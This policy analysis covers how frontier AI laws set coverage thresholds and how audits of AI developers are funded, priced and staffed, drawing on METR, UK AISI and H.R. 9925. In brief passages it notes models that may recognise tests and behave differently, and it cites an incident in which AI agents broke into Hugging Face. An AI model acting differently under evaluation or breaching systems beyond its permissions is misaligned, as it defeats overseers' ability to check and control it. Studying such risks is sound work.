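Ideally, a law would apply directly to the most capable or dangerous systems. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. They acknowledge that legislators more often use computing power, revenue or spending because these imperfect proxies are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a law triggered by dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them.

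| Trigger | What it measures | How a developer could stay below it | Whom it covers by mistake | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train a model | Build on existing models; use more computing power when the model runs | Developers of older, inefficient models | Developers of small models with strong reasoning |
| AI spending | A company's outlay on AI research or computing | Split spending among affiliates; classify it as something else | Companies that spend heavily on weak models | Efficient laboratories; those that build on free models |
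| Revenue | Sales by the company and, usually, its affiliates | Postpone sales; keep models for internal use | Large groups with a small AI laboratory | Well-funded laboratories with no product |

Training compute was a reasonable proxy for capability while developers improved models mainly by making training runs larger. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, weakened that connection. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train o1 to reason before answering, and it performs better when it has more time to reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations, although it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

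A developer has several other ways to build a capable model without crossing the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who list fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computing power each time a model runs. The last needs no extra training, and none of the regimes that *Beyond Training* compares imposes a duty on it. Regulators would also struggle to notice a false compute figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the compute rules it examines rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

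A fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate over time, missing some capable models and covering some weaker ones. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, four years after a model was trained with 10^26 operations, a developer could match it with an eighth as many and stay well below the threshold. Older, less efficient models would remain above it. As hardware gets cheaper, more companies will also be able to afford 10^26 operations, though their models may by then be far behind the best.

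Even an honest developer may not know what computing power to count toward a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computing power used to generate artificial training data, repeat part of a run that failed, or test a technique that did not work. If states answer differently, the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

Measuring spending per model raises similar accounting questions. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. The developer had improved it by distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, and the figure left out the cost of training the teacher model. Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on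 a project, including abandoned versions, but exempt work that only reduces risks to society. Otherwise a developer near the threshold would save money by testing less. They would also require itemised reports that an auditor can check.

The company-wide total that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose avoids the need to assign each expense to a model. A developer might still divide its spending among several legal entities to keep each below the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking, labour and bankruptcy law by treating companies under common control as one. An attempt would also be easy to spot because so few companies work at the frontier.

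Revenue is simpler to verify because companies already keep audited accounts, but it is the weakest indicator of risk. It measures only what a developer sells, so a laboratory that uses a powerful model only internally could stay below the threshold for years. Revenue is a better indicator of who can pay. When a California State Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 alongside the compute test, it said it wanted to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. According to a later Assembly analysis, amendments made to address opposition raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030. At the $100 million threshold, a $1 million audit would have cost a newly covered developer up to 1 percent of its revenue.

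CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that US bills often combine a high compute threshold with a test of revenue or computing cost. If a law covers only developers that meet both tests, it burdens fewer small companies, but a developer can avoid the law by staying below either threshold. If meeting one test is enough, avoidance is harder, but the law covers more companies. Casper and colleagues prefer separate triggers for cost and compute because developers can substitute one for the other, for example by replacing expensive human-written data with machine-generated data, which is cheaper but takes far more computing power.

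### The jump in cost at the threshold

A developer that crosses a threshold goes from light duties to all the heavier ones at once. In California, every frontier developer must report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also have a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The increase in duties is larger in Illinois, where a developer that passes $500 million in revenue will have 90 days to retain an independent auditor from January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

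Suppose, with invented figures, that compliance costs $0.5 million a year for developers with less than $500 million in revenue and $5 million for those above that threshold. A developer with $499 million in revenue that sells another $2 million worth of services at a 40 percent margin earns $0.8 million more but pays $4.5 million more for compliance. It would need about $11 million in additional sales to cover the added compliance cost, so it would be better off staying below the threshold than ending up with revenue between $500 million and roughly $511 million.

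Many labour rules in France begin to apply at 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found that firms cluster just below that size. This suggests that firms respond to the incentive to stay below a threshold.

Frontier developers have less reason to stay below the threshold when it is based on revenue. A company whose sales double every year would grow from $500 million to $511 million in less than two weeks, and its investors would object to giving up that growth to save $4.5 million. It could more easily postpone a few sales from December to January, which could delay coverage for a year if the law counts only the previous calendar year's revenue. The federal bill H.R. 9925 makes this less effective by measuring revenue over 36 months. Compute thresholds are easier to avoid, because a developer can train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations instead of 10^26 and probably lose little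 capability. California's threshold has applied only since January 2026, too short a time to show how developers will respond.

Tiers split the jump in compliance costs into smaller steps. If legislators replaced the $4.5 million step with three steps of $1.5 million, at $500 million, $1 billion and $2 billion in revenue, a developer reaching the first threshold would need less than $4 million in extra sales to break even. Heavier duties would apply only when its revenue was two and four times as large. However, regulators would have to monitor three thresholds instead of one.

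Legislators could also phase in the duties over time, for example by requiring a framework in the first year after a company crosses the threshold and an audit in the second. Fees are easier to phase in than audits. A fee of 0.1 percent of revenue above $500 million would rise smoothly from zero at the threshold to $100,000 at $600 million and $4.5 million at $5 billion. An audit has a minimum cost, but its depth can vary. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, in which auditors at higher levels see more confidential information and take less on trust. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second, as a near-term goal, for the companies closest to the state of the art.

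### The cost of delay

All these percentages cover only the price of a review, but waiting for the result can cost far more. For example, a one-month delay to a product that would earn $1 billion a year forgoes about $83 million in revenue. The same product would earn back the price of a $1 million audit in about nine hours.

The real loss is usually smaller. If the delayed model would replace one that already earns $700 million a year, a month's delay costs $25 million in revenue, or $10 million in profit at a 40 percent margin. Some customers will wait, so part of the revenue comes later. Even so, the delay costs ten times as much as the audit. Delay also matters more where new models overtake old ones every year, because a model that would stay near the front for 12 months loses a twelfth of that time to a one-month delay.

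*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a system modelled on aircraft certification, in which a regulator would authorise both the training and the release of the largest models. The report lists regulatory overhead among the five main challenges. It also expects the risk of stricter, slower approvals in future to deter misconduct, because they could leave a developer far behind its competitors. If the threat of delay is strong enough to deter misconduct, delay must also be expensive for a developer that has done nothing wrong.

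Defenders of thresholds can reply that most frontier laws don't make developers wait, so the objection applies mainly to bills like Representative Gottheimer's. Even under such a bill, a high threshold shortens the queue. A regulator that can complete 12 reviews a year can keep up with five developers that each submit two models a year, but with 20 such developers the backlog would grow.

A developer may also cross a threshold long before it makes a profit. A developer that still depends on investors' money could pay for a $1 million audit far more easily than it could withstand a delay of several months.

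### Models and developers below the threshold

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry less about evasion than about a small developer building a dangerous model. If the ability to help someone make a biological weapon spreads to models well behind the frontier, a law that covers only the largest developers will miss many of those models. They still think such a law would be necessary, because the most advanced systems will pose risks of their own. For the models it misses, they suggest investing in the protection of critical infrastructure and perhaps a separate regime for a manageable group of riskier companies, but they admit they have no very good answer.

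Lowering the threshold would bring in more of these developers, along with many that pose little risk. Brundage and colleagues warn that small start-ups that cannot undergo even a basic audit might not launch their products. They suggest expert regulators could rapidly exempt low-risk companies, which would make a lower threshold easier to tolerate. The regulator would need enough skilled staff to decide these cases, and companies would bear some cost in applying for an exemption.

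Some critics think existing proposals already reach too far. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill that he attributed to Anthropic. The bill treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems, and he said it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* also says that falling computing costs may bring more companies under the Illinois law. The concern is stronger for duties that depend on compute alone. When a law's top tier also requires $500 million in revenue, cheaper computing alone cannot push a start-up into it.

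A revenue test does not identify dangerous specialised models. Brundage and colleagues note that a system trained on certain kinds of data could be dangerous in one field despite scoring poorly on general tests, and they suggest an additional trigger based on specific risks. Such a trigger would cover some small laboratories. A $1 million audit would take 5 percent of a laboratory's $20 million budget, so legislators would have to subsidise the review, simplify it, or accept the burden on small companies that thresholds are meant to prevent.

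## The view that competing private auditors can spread the setup costs

A private auditor has to build test suites, hire specialists and set up secure procedures before its first review, but it can reuse most of this for later clients. Supporters of private auditing expect several firms to recover these setup costs through fees from the developers they review. Taxpayers would not have to pay in advance, and no developer would bear the whole cost of a test suite that others also need. The firms would compete on price and method. If one found a cheaper way to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, developers would hire it and its rivals would have to catch up.

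Competition on method matters because nobody yet knows the best way to test an AI system. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), AI companies and outside evaluators agree that the science of evaluation is far from sufficient to ensure that systems behave as people intend. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, told NPR that results are less accurate for systems of several interacting agents than for single models. A regulator that adopted one method today might keep using it long after better ones appeared. Several auditors can try different methods, and an auditor that invests in a poor test loses its own money rather than public money.

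Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* makes a similar case. Scale, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, announced that the US AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had chosen it as an evaluator. Scale said that developers of any size could test a model once and share the results with safety institutes in several countries, and that governments would avoid the cost and delay of building their own test facilities. This is a vendor's view of its own product. Meta, an AI developer, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025, which shows how quickly an evaluator's independence can come into question.

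An auditor can reuse a test suite only if its clients don't see the questions. A developer that saw the questions could train its model to answer them, and the auditor would have to write new ones. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which an outside evaluator kept its test prompts hidden from Google. If such arrangements work for larger audits, they would protect both the auditor's investment and the test's integrity.

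### From regulatory markets to federal licences

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the theory in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into detailed rules for AI, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to voters. Under their scheme, a government decides what outcomes it wants, then licenses and supervises private regulators, which work out how to achieve them. AI companies must buy regulatory services from one of these regulators but may choose which.

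The policy nonprofit Fathom introduced a closely related scheme, the IVO model, in June 2025, according to an October 2026 CNBC report. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators without government oversight could come to depend on the large laboratories for revenue and start approving whatever they were shown. Fathom helped draft the federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, and OpenAI told one of the sponsors that it supported the IVO provision. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces the bill to a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Legislators in Connecticut and Virginia have also moved towards using IVOs.

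The U.S. House of Representatives bill leaves less to the market than Hadfield and Clark proposed. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for assessments and approve each applicant's benchmarks and methods in advance. An IVO that departs from its approved plan in a way that materially impairs its work must lose its licence. Auditors could still compete on method, but their plans would need to be flexible enough to let them adopt better tests.

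Working out which auditor is best is a harder problem. Hadfield and Clark's scheme depends on the government judging private regulators by their results, which is feasible when failures are common enough to count. But catastrophes are rare, so a careful auditor and a careless one might both have spotless records for years. Developers could compare their prices much more easily than the quality of their work, and the careless auditor would probably charge less.

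H.R. 9925 has two partial answers. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce an auditor's findings, though some of the work would then be paid for twice. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and the developer had not adequately corrected it. But the bill would shield licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. That protection should make insurance cheaper and encourage firms to enter the market, but it would also remove one of the usual penalties for careless work.

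### What four levels of audit buy

The price of an audit depends on how much the auditor accepts without checking. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated the cost of the four levels of assurance they propose for frontier AI.

| Level of assurance | Typical length and access | Problems it can detect | Problems it can miss | Rough cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; outside access to versions of one system | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documentation | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
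| 2. Moderate | Months; partial internal access, company records and staff interviews | Negligence; selective use of favourable test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
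| 4. Very high | Continuous; includes hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

After a limited audit, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This finding applies to one system and soon goes out of date. In a moderate audit, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests, asks staff how they decide on releases in practice, and checks that customers are using the model it examined. In a high-assurance audit, the auditor watches major training runs and releases as they happen. A very-high-assurance audit is meant to satisfy even a party that expects the developer to cheat, such as a rival government checking compliance with an international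 agreement.

Brundage and colleagues call their figures loose and very uncertain estimates. Their dates for levels 3 and 4 also assumed that large investments would begin soon. They think automation could lower costs over time, and so could spreading the initial infrastructure spending over more audits. However, as the consequences of missing a problem grow, auditors may have good reason to spend more on computing power, which could cancel the savings.

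The estimates give a price for each engagement without separating the auditor's setup costs from its work for each client, so they cannot be used to calculate how much an auditor would save by gaining a second client. According to the descriptions of the levels, much of a limited audit consists of running prepared tests, which an auditor can reuse. At higher levels the auditor spends more time on one company's records, staff and computer systems, and little of that work helps with the next client.

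The highest assurance levels also differ from the market that supporters of private auditing describe. Brundage and colleagues specify that someone other than the audited company must fund a high-assurance audit, and that several accredited auditors should take part. Very high assurance calls for separate teams with no shared dependencies. Each team would then need its own tools, so society would deliberately pay the setup cost more than once to reduce the chance that one mistake or one corrupt auditor spoils the result.

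### How auditors qualify

Every admission requirement adds to the costs an auditor must recover from clients. Under California's AB 1405, an auditor must register before assessing the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI model needs to comply with state law. According to Mondaq, an applicant must describe its services, list its accreditations and submit a standard operating procedure that refers to recognised technical and auditing standards. It must then keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

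The independence rules may cost auditors more than the paperwork does. An auditor cannot review its own earlier work, or accept a client if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also cannot assign anyone to an audit who, within the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of that audit. Former employees of AI developers often have the most relevant experience, so an auditor that hires them will sometimes have to keep them off its most important projects for a year. The law treats licensed accountants in good standing as already meeting some of the independence and reporting requirements, which gives accounting firms a small advantage over new specialist auditors.

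IVO status under SB 813 is voluntary and builds on registration. Applicants must show expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the measures used in an assessment. Each IVO must report annually on its methods, changes in its governance and any funding sources that bear on its independence.

H.R. 9925 has separate rules for compliance auditors and IVOs. A large developer's compliance auditor needs demonstrated competence but no licence. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the findings. An IVO, which needs a licence, would have to disclose its funding and revenue and check its staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. It would lose its licence if a later change compromised its independence from the AI industry.

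Application fees are unlikely to matter much. California will charge registered auditors an annual fee, while the federal bill's licensing provisions set no application fee for IVOs. To use invented figures, a $50,000 fee would raise an auditor's fixed costs of $3 million a year by less than 2 percent. Hiring the specialists needed for a convincing application would cost far more.

The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs hold licences, whether they can meet demand and what prevents others from entering the market. The GAO would evaluate the IVOs' independence and recommend changes. It could warn Congress of a shortage of auditors, but it would have no power to license more.

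### How many auditors a market can support

Competition requires at least two auditors, and each has to pay its own fixed costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor charges each client $2 million a year, spends $1 million on that client's review, and has fixed costs of $3 million regardless of how many clients it has. Each client contributes $1 million towards the fixed costs, so the auditor needs three clients to break even. The general formula is:

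clients needed = K/(p − v)

K is the auditor's yearly fixed cost, p is the fee and v is the cost of reviewing one client. The table assumes that each developer hires one auditor and that the auditors share the work equally. Under these assumptions, eight developers can support at most two auditors, and 30 can support at most ten.

| Developers | Auditors | Clients per auditor | Average cost of a review | Total cost |
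|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | about $1.4 million | $11 million |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | $1.75 million | $14 million |
| 8 | 3 | fewer than 3 | about $2.1 million | $17 million |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | $1.1 million | $33 million |
| 30 | 5 | 6 | $1.5 million | $45 million |
| 30 | 10 | 3 | $2 million | $60 million |

With eight developers, a second auditor adds $375,000 a year to the average cost of a review. A third raises the average above the $2 million fee, so at least one auditor loses money. With 30 developers, going from one auditor to five adds only $400,000. A larger market can therefore have much more competition for a similar increase in average cost.

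A single auditor has the lowest costs but no need to pass the savings on. With eight clients paying $2 million each, it would take in $16 million, spend $11 million and keep $5 million. If a second auditor entered and competition brought the fee down to $1.75 million, each developer would pay $250,000 less, even though the two auditors together would spend $3 million more than one would.

That competition would be fragile in a small market. At a fee of $1.75 million, two auditors with four clients each only break even. Suppose both charge $2 million, and then one cuts its fee to $1.6 million and wins two of the other's clients. With six clients, it makes a profit of $600,000, while its rival, with two clients still paying $2 million each, loses $1 million. If the rival matches the lower fee and wins back its clients, both lose $600,000 a year. Eventually one may leave the market, and the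 other can then raise its fee.

The maximum number of auditors also depends on the assumed costs. If fixed costs are $5 million instead of $3 million, each auditor needs five clients, so eight developers support one auditor and 30 support six. Cheap audits can also be hard to sustain. Suppose an auditor charges $450,000, the middle of the range for limited assurance, and spends $250,000 on each client. It would need 15 clients to cover fixed costs of $3 million. Eight developers could not support it, though a firm that sold only limited audits would probably need only a cheaper test suite.

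Supporters of private auditing can point out that auditors may have other customers. If unrelated work paid for half of the $3 million, an auditor would need only two covered developers as clients, and eight developers could support four auditors. Large consulting firms have an advantage here because they already have computer security staff, offices and legal departments. Relying on other work can also create conflicts of interest, since the AI developers most in need of auditors are also potential consulting customers.

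Auditors could also share expensive equipment and expertise. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues, who warn that a proper evaluation may need experts in privacy, mental health, computer security, bias and physical safety. Few small firms could employ all these experts full time. H.R. 9925 would let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for the whole.

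Suppose $2 million of each auditor's $3 million setup cost is for specialised tests, and two auditors instead share one set of tests, bought at cost from a single laboratory. The total cost of auditing eight developers falls from $14 million to $12 million, and the average per developer falls from $1.75 million to $1.5 million. Developers can still choose their auditor, but both auditors now depend on the same tests, so switching auditors will not help if the laboratory overlooks a dangerous capability.

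### The present supply of evaluators

Most organisations that now evaluate frontier AI are small nonprofits, and they do not yet recover their setup costs in the way proponents of this view expect. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, is probably the best known. It has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024.

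That money does not come from audit fees. METR's *Featured Research* lists reviews of several Anthropic risk reports and an investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and METR accepts no payment for such work. It relies mainly on donations, which it refuses from employees of frontier AI companies, and gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. The developers give it free access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they meter use.

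METR's work shows that one evaluator can apply its expertise to several developers, but it gives little evidence that fees could pay for that expertise, because donors fund it. In its *november 2025 progress report* (2025), METR told potential donors that each of its main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. A fundraising target is a poor measure of an auditor's fixed costs, but this one suggests that the $3 million in the illustration is not excessive.

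Private investors have also become interested. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models perform industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. If eight developers each paid $2 million a year for an audit, their auditors would together earn $16 million a year, or 40% of what Vals alone raised. Its investors presumably expect the company to sell to many other customers, such as businesses choosing which model to use.

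Large firms are entering too. Booz Allen, a technology and defence contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Anthropic is embedding staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for this work directly but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It has also discussed embedded evaluation with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own funds. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

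Finding enough independent auditors may be harder than finding enough money. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the companies they would examine. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier laboratories are well placed to test their models.

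The federal requirement that an IVO be independent of the AI industry could therefore determine how many auditors there are. If the Under Secretary counted past employment, family ties or free tokens against an applicant, many of the most experienced evaluators might not qualify. A looser rule would allow more competition but would not satisfy the people who distrust the existing groups.

The law also still creates little demand for audits. Illinois's audit requirement does not take effect until January 2028, and neither California nor Congress has adopted one. Lau and colleagues suggest that states may now move faster than Congress. An auditor that expands before 2028 has to rely on voluntary contracts, donors or patient investors.

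Even where the law requires audits, the initial market may be small. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that five to ten American companies are building frontier systems. At the costs in the illustration, that would support one to three auditors if they had no other work. More developers may come under state laws as their revenue grows, but an auditor must pay its staff in the meantime.

### Concentration and queues in older audit markets

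Financial auditing shows that even a very large market can end up with few suppliers. Eight accounting firms led the business in the 1980s. Mergers reduced them to five, and in 2002 Arthur Andersen collapsed after the accounting scandal at its client Enron. That left Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four. In 2008 the GAO reported that these firms audited 98 percent of US public companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, but it saw no need for immediate action.

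Thousands of public companies need an audit, so a shortage of clients cannot explain why so few firms serve the largest ones. Multinational companies want an auditor with staff in many countries, deep technical knowledge and a name that investors recognise, and smaller firms struggle to provide all of these. Conflict rules may also prevent a company from hiring a Big Four firm that sells it extensive consulting services, and the company may not want to share an auditor with its closest competitor. The break-even calculation therefore gives only an upper limit on the number of AI auditors.

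Having several firms does not guarantee careful work either. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted because they had more than one agency to choose from. A ban on fees that depend on the result, like the one H.R. 9925 applies to compliance audits, would not stop a developer from hiring a more lenient firm the following year.

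California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her they must be careful because they want developers to let them back in. This pressure is greater for an auditor that depends on one client. O'Shaughnessy worries that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it, which makes it harder for auditors to win support for deeper changes. Competition would reward auditors for providing that minimum cheaply unless a regulator checked the quality of their work.

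A shortage of auditors can also create queues. In 2017 the EU adopted stricter rules for medical devices. Private certification bodies check most devices above the lowest risk class before sale, and each had to qualify again under the new rules. When the rules took effect in May 2021, only about 20 bodies had done so, far fewer than under the old system. Manufacturers also needed new certificates for devices already on the market, so demand for certification rose as supply fell. In 2023 the EU postponed the main deadline from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others, partly to prevent device shortages.

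H.R. 9925 guards against the most extreme version of this problem by giving very large developers a year to comply after the first IVO with capacity is licensed. But that single licence would start the year for all of them. If five developers needed an IVO and the only licensed one could serve two, the other three could face civil penalties of up to $1 million a day once the year ended. In the meantime, the IVO could charge almost any fee, since each developer would be bidding to avoid the penalty.

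High fees would attract other auditors, but a new firm would need time to recruit specialists, prepare its plan and obtain a licence. Legislators could avoid the rush by starting the countdown to the deadline only when licensed IVOs had enough combined capacity to assess every covered developer. The GAO's yearly report would already contain much of the information needed to apply this rule. But a slow start by auditors would then postpone the assessments, and developers that wanted a delay would have little reason to help new auditors get established.

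## The view that a public evaluator should carry the setup costs

A government could build its own evaluator instead of waiting for private auditors. Supporters point out that test suites, secure computers and teams of weapons specialists are expensive to assemble and cheap to reuse. A single public body could assemble them once and review every covered developer. Nobody would pay for a second set, and no auditor would need several clients to break even.

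The case is strongest where the government already owns what an evaluator needs. To judge whether a model could help someone build a chemical weapon, a tester has to know where amateurs usually fail, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) expects a government agency to obtain and use classified information more easily than a private auditor would. Governments also have computing resources, whereas a private auditor would have to rent or build an equivalent. The US Department of Energy already runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing among its resources.

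Setup costs are large when the government has to start from nothing. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a much bigger American evaluation centre, with its own high-security computing, would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. If the facilities lasted five years, the setup cost would add $31 million to $55 million a year. A second body with the same facilities would have to pay the same setup cost before it could test any models.

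### Natural monopoly and public goods

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one supplier can serve all of it more cheaply than two or more could. If an evaluator's setup costs K a year and each review costs v, one evaluator can review n developers for K + nv. If k evaluators split the same developers, the total is kK + nv, and the extra (k − 1)K pays for duplicate tests and equipment. At the invented setup cost of $3 million used earlier for private auditors, three evaluators would cost $6 million a year more than one.

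The saving from using one evaluator lasts only while it has room for every developer. Once its secure facility is fully booked, it has to build another, at about the same cost a competitor would face. It runs short of specialists early, because a specialist who spends a month on one developer's records cannot spend that month on another's.

A public good is something one person can use without leaving less of it for others. Under the strict definition, it must also be hard to stop anyone from using it. Evaluation software fits well because a tenth auditor can copy it at almost no cost. Private firms tend to produce too little of such goods. For example, if a set of tests cost $10 million to build and was worth $3 million to each of five auditors, it would be worth $15 million to them together. But none of them would build it alone, and each would prefer to wait for another to pay.

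The natural-monopoly and public-goods arguments support different policies. The first is a reason to have one evaluator, but that evaluator could be a private company with regulated prices, like many electricity networks. The second is a reason for taxpayers to fund a tool that any number of private auditors could use. The full case for a government evaluator depends on both arguments, and on the government being good at the work.

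| Part of an evaluation | Cheaper from one supplier? | Can many evaluators use it at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Software for running tests | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential test questions | Yes | Yes, if all of them keep the questions secret |
| Classified knowledge of weapons | Yes, because governments already hold it | Yes, among people with security clearance |
| Secure computing facility | Yes, until it is full | Only while it has spare capacity |
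| Computing power for each test | Mostly no | No |
| Reading records and interviewing staff | No | No |
| Published findings | Yes | Yes |

Ten evaluators can use the same confidential questions as easily as one, but each additional user makes a leak more likely, and a leak would spoil the questions for everyone. This favours keeping them inside one organisation, even though sharing them costs almost nothing.

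The savings from a shared test suite also depend on how long it lasts. IFP, a Washington think tank, says tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so an evaluator could hire most of its engineers early and move them to other work later. That may be optimistic. H.R. 9925 is written on the assumption that auditors' methods will become obsolete, and AISI is studying whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A $20 million suite (another invented figure) costs $2 million a year if it lasts ten years and $10 million a year if it lasts two. A short life makes duplication even more wasteful, which helps the case for one evaluator, but it also means the public would keep paying for setup.

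Sharing does little to reduce computing costs, because an evaluator has to pay for most of the computing again with each new model. In July 2026 AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that cheaper ones risk understating what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

### Proposals for mandatory government testing

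Representative Josh Gottheimer's bill, which would have the National Security Agency review models before release, grew out of dissatisfaction with voluntary testing. On June 2, Gottheimer said that developers must share dangerously capable models with the government before releasing them (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He acknowledged that responsible companies had cooperated so far but did not trust all of them to keep doing so.

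U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had already proposed compulsory testing in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to start a programme covering every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. They could not release a covered model, even as open source, without complying. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. Testers would try to defeat each model's safeguards with methods at least as strong as the attacks expected from outsiders, and some tests could be classified. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

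The bill provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out. The department would have to cover the setup cost from its existing budget, taking money from its other work. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, also included an evaluation programme for advanced AI in a draft bill that her office published.

Other groups want to build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants CAISI to lead the development of mandatory requirements and wants a permanent office in the department to enforce them, the Miami Herald reported. Under its plan, a company would have to pass the review to qualify for government contracts. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, complains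 in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that CAISI has neither a basis in statute nor appropriate funding. Sexton would accept either CAISI or licensed private auditors as the reviewer, but he wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year either way.

These supporters argue mostly from security and independence, and say little about setup costs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comes closest to making the cost argument. It comments on a proposed framework that would create a market of private assessors from scratch, and suggests that with roughly five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent.

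### What public evaluators spend and produce

AISI is the best-funded example with published figures. It has more than 100 technical staff and received £66 million in the 2025/26 financial year. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned to give it £60 million in each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If AISI spent the extra money evenly over the three financial years to March 2030, its yearly budget would rise to £100 million.

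AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025, according to its director (Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*). It had been testing for about two years by then, which at its 2025/26 budget comes to £132 million, or about £4.4 million (roughly $6 million) per model.

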